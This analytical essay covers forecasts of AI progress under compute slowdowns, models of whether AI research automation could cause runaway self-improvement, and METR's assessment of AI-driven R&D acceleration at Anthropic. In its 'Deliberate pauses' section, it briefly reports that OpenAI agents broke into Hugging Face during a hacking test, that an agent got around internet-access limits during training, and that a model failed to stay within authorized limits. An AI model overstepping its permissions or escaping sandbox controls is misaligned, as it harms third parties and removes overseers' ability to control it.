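Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of the link between compute and METR's time horizon. In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also take compute. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, then

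growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete tasks that take people a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is greater for longer tasks because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

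The assumption about effective compute was tested on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the horizon within each family and benchmark, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Most of these horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

The forecast's dates are outdated because they assume that the horizon doubles every seven months, and it has recently doubled about every four. At that pace, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 would reach a month of work (167 hours) around May 2027, before the expected slowdown. The model also doesn't explain the faster growth, because OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate, about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Something other than total compute, such as the shift towards reinforcement learning, must have contributed.

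If proportionality holds from now on, and a four-month doubling time goes with fourfold growth in compute, slower growth would have these effects:

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4 months |
| 2.5-fold | 6 months |
| 1.5-fold | 14 months |
| 1.3-fold | 21 months |

The model assumes that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems could speed up research without more chips, the horizon could grow faster than the table shows.

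Nesov expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If it grows fourfold a year before then, it would grow about 1.5-fold a year afterward, close to what better chips provide with no increase in spending. He calculates that the scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Progress would continue, but abilities expected within a few years on current trends might take decades.

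The slowdown would probably be gradual. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was new. If companies kept buying chips at the 2025 level, chips improved 30% a year and nobody retired old ones, the stock would still grow 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third.

Toby Ord wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This fits his argument that developers increasingly have to pay for longer inference to make progress. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, sees no sign of a limit. In April 2026 he predicted a further 1,000-fold increase in effective compute by the end of 2028. That requires about 13-fold growth a year, close to the 12-fold growth that would result if compute grew fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year.

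Suleyman and Ord could both be right about 2027 and 2028, because Suleyman is forecasting computing power and Ord is forecasting progress. Computing power could keep growing as fast as before while each increase brought less progress. Suleyman's figures for 2030 are harder to defend. He considers it plausible that the world will then add 200 gigawatts of AI computing every year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $7.6 trillion a year, about ten times what the four largest spenders plan for 2026. His company also sells computing power, so it has an interest in the prediction.

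### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also choose to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. After an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October and hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

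The pause on tool use seems to have been short. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work. OpenAI's researchers also used more AI in October than in September, so the pause was either brief or limited to a few models.

If a time horizon doubles every four months, a one-month pause would leave it only 16% below its old trend, and the gap wouldn't grow once progress resumed. But a lasting limit on the growth of compute would widen the gap every month.

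Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

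Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. In October, the company disclosed in its share-sale prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But it will not slow down on its own beyond accepting evaluators, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that stops alone risks losing customers to its rivals, but a law can hold back a whole industry for decades, as the US ban on supersonic flight over land did.

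## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI caused most of the speedup. But people still direct the research, and outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. The figures also don't show that the process is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

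### A technology that can do research

If AI systems could do AI research themselves, a better model would also be better at research, and each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Progress could then be faster than exponential. By contrast, solar panels can't design better solar panels, and although engineers have long used computers to design chips, chip makers still needed more and more researchers.

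*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) is the best-known analysis of whether AI could speed up its own development. It focuses on software, meaning training methods, data and model designs, because companies can improve these without waiting for new chip factories.

Let A be software efficiency, or how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort so far. In a simple model,

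A = R^r

so each doubling of cumulative effort yields r doublings of efficiency. Suppose that AI supplies all the effort and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. The table shows the length of each doubling in months if the first takes six.

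| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, slows when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would occur within 21 months, so some limit outside the model would have to slow growth before then.

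Transistor density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which gives an r of about 5. Density still grew only exponentially, because people did the research and their number grew slowly. A high r leads to acceleration only if the technology itself does the research.

### How large is r for AI?

Eth and Davidson compared software progress in several areas of computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, so r is probably above 1. If so, the first systems able to automate all AI research could produce far more capable ones within months, even without more chips.

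The answer depends on what counts as research effort. AI research requires chips for experiments as well as researchers, and companies have been adding chips quickly. If ten times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a tenth as much compute for experiments.

The table assumes that each year software efficiency triples, the number of researchers doubles and compute for experiments quadruples. The last column gives the strength of the feedback loop, which is r multiplied by the share of research effort that AI can supply. AI can supply researchers but not chips. The loop sustains itself only if its strength is at least 1.

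| What counts as research effort | Growth in effort per year | r | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 2-fold | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Researchers and chips equally | 2.8-fold | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Chips only | 4-fold | 0.8 | 0 |

The same history can therefore imply either runaway growth or no feedback. Eth and Davidson used the number of researchers, as in the first row, but they also treat limited compute for experiments as a major obstacle. They expect better algorithms to reduce the compute that experiments need, as has happened in the past. That would help less if many improvements only show their value in large models, as the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest.

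The other obstacle Eth and Davidson discuss is training time, because each new generation of models can take months to train. Better software can shorten training, but a shorter run means a smaller gain in effective compute. If efficiency rises fourfold, a company can train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time, or one with four times the effective compute in the same time as before. Eth and Davidson think these obstacles would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion.

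A loop with a strength below 1 can still make progress faster. If its strength is s, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further improvement of s%, then s²%, and so on. The total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

If the number of researchers and chips keeps growing as before, a loop strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the rate of software progress, and growth is then exponential at that higher rate. So an AI company that improves its software twice as fast as before is not necessarily close to a runaway loop.

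### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

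METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering all its evidence, METR estimated that progress had sped up overall by a factor of about 2, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR later got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. Three of those models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

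Other ways of analysing the scores gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged that progress on messier work might have accelerated less.

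METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, software progress must have accelerated by much more than 1.9 times. Suppose that before the acceleration, compute grew fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 12-fold. If index points rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, an acceleration of 1.9 times requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 12^1.9, or about 112, each year. With compute still growing fourfold, software efficiency would have to grow 28-fold a year.

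| Acceleration in index points | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.3 times | 25-fold | 6-fold |
| 1.9 times | 112-fold | 28-fold |
| 3 times | 1,728-fold | 432-fold |

The last row is hard to believe, and even a change from 3-fold to 28-fold would be extraordinary. The index may have risen faster than the underlying efficiency, for example because Anthropic trained its models on more tasks that resemble the benchmarks. METR also considered a large acceleration surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on compute, according to a German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

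### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

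Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggests such contributions could come soon.

In informal polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. That was twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

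Experiments show why such estimates need checking. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recounts METR's finding that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower in early 2025, even though the programmers thought the tools were saving them time. METR began a new experiment that August, but many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the least willing to give it up, so the experiment is likely to underestimate the benefit. Task times also became unreliable when programmers ran several AI agents at once.

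The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks doesn't by itself speed up progress. One reason is Amdahl's law, which describes how much extra processors speed up a program. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work of developing a model and leaves the rest unchanged. Making that 55% six times as fast would make the whole project 1.8 times as fast. Making it 12 times as fast would make the project only 2 times as fast, and even doing it instantly would make the project only 2.2 times as fast. A twofold acceleration at the company is therefore compatible with employees' much larger estimates. Going much further would require AI to speed up the remaining 45%, which might include choosing research directions or waiting for experiments to finish.

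### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Naam calculates that the current feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If the threshold for that is a strength of 1, the current loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up software progress by 11–25% according to the formula above.

METR's estimates imply a much stronger loop than Naam's estimate does. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 28-fold a year is about three times as fast as growth of 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it makes software progress about 2.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This implies a loop strength of a little over 0.5, which is only about half the threshold.

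The calculation is rough because the formula applies to a loop that has had time to settle, but METR's data cover only a year. The loop could also strengthen as AI takes over more research tasks, so a strength of 0.5 today doesn't rule out a runaway loop later.

Naam's data on OpenAI's research tasks end in July, about three months before METR's data on Anthropic. His main evidence is that AI agents still need people to guide their work. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none by itself.

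Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help. He thinks research would still face diminishing returns, and that runaway self-improvement would require a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so a strong feedback loop should appear in OpenAI's results too. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. METR's chart shows Anthropic's index rising by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on LessWrong. Dividing that by 1.9 gives Anthropic's rate before October 2025, about 15 points a year, which is close to OpenAI's current rate.

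The two indices use different benchmarks, so their points aren't fully comparable. Still, a difference this large suggests part of Anthropic's acceleration came from something specific to the company. OpenAI may also have benefited from AI earlier, in which case its rate of progress would already have been higher in August 2025.

According to Mowshowitz, simply extending the trend puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Even if none of these limits stops progress, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development might be too weak to sustain itself.

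### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

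Anthropic's earlier public reports are a reason to want outside checks. In August, it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

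The difference matters because Anthropic uses thresholds for AI's effect on research to decide when the risks have changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) found problems with Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a small staff survey. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence.

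METR's independence had limits too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and improving its models' abilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

### A step up or a lasting acceleration?

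METR's chart might show a one-time jump, a permanently higher growth rate or both. dprkay redrew the chart with help from Claude Opus 5.5 and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted the scores well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the estimate to 1.69 times. A jump without faster growth afterwards didn't fit the scores.

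The explanations predict different gains over the next year. The table assumes that the old rate was about 15 points a year.

| What happens next | Gain over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| The old rate returns | 15 points |
| Growth continues at 1.63 times the old rate | 25 points |
| Growth continues at 1.9 times the old rate | 29 points |
| Growth accelerates by another factor of 1.9 | 55 points |

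A year of data should show whether the old rate has returned, because the gap between 15 and 29 points equals about three doublings of the time horizon. A year probably won't be enough to distinguish 25 points from 29. The first three outcomes are also compatible with a loop strength below 1. There would be evidence of a runaway loop only if the rate kept rising from one period to the next without a matching increase in chips or staff.

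Results from outside Anthropic would help show whether the acceleration is real or reflects better preparation for benchmarks. Once the company releases its newer models, other researchers can test them on tasks that Anthropic hasn't seen. If AI is the main cause of the acceleration, OpenAI and Google should also speed up as their researchers adopt similar tools. Developers should also need much less compute to reach a fixed level of ability. If Anthropic published its estimates, a 28-fold yearly fall in compute would be easy to distinguish from a threefold one.

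Growth in compute is expected to slow, perhaps from 2028, which would provide another test. If the loop is below the threshold, it amplifies growth that comes from adding chips and researchers, so AI progress should slow when compute grows more slowly. If the loop is above the threshold, progress could keep accelerating despite the slowdown.
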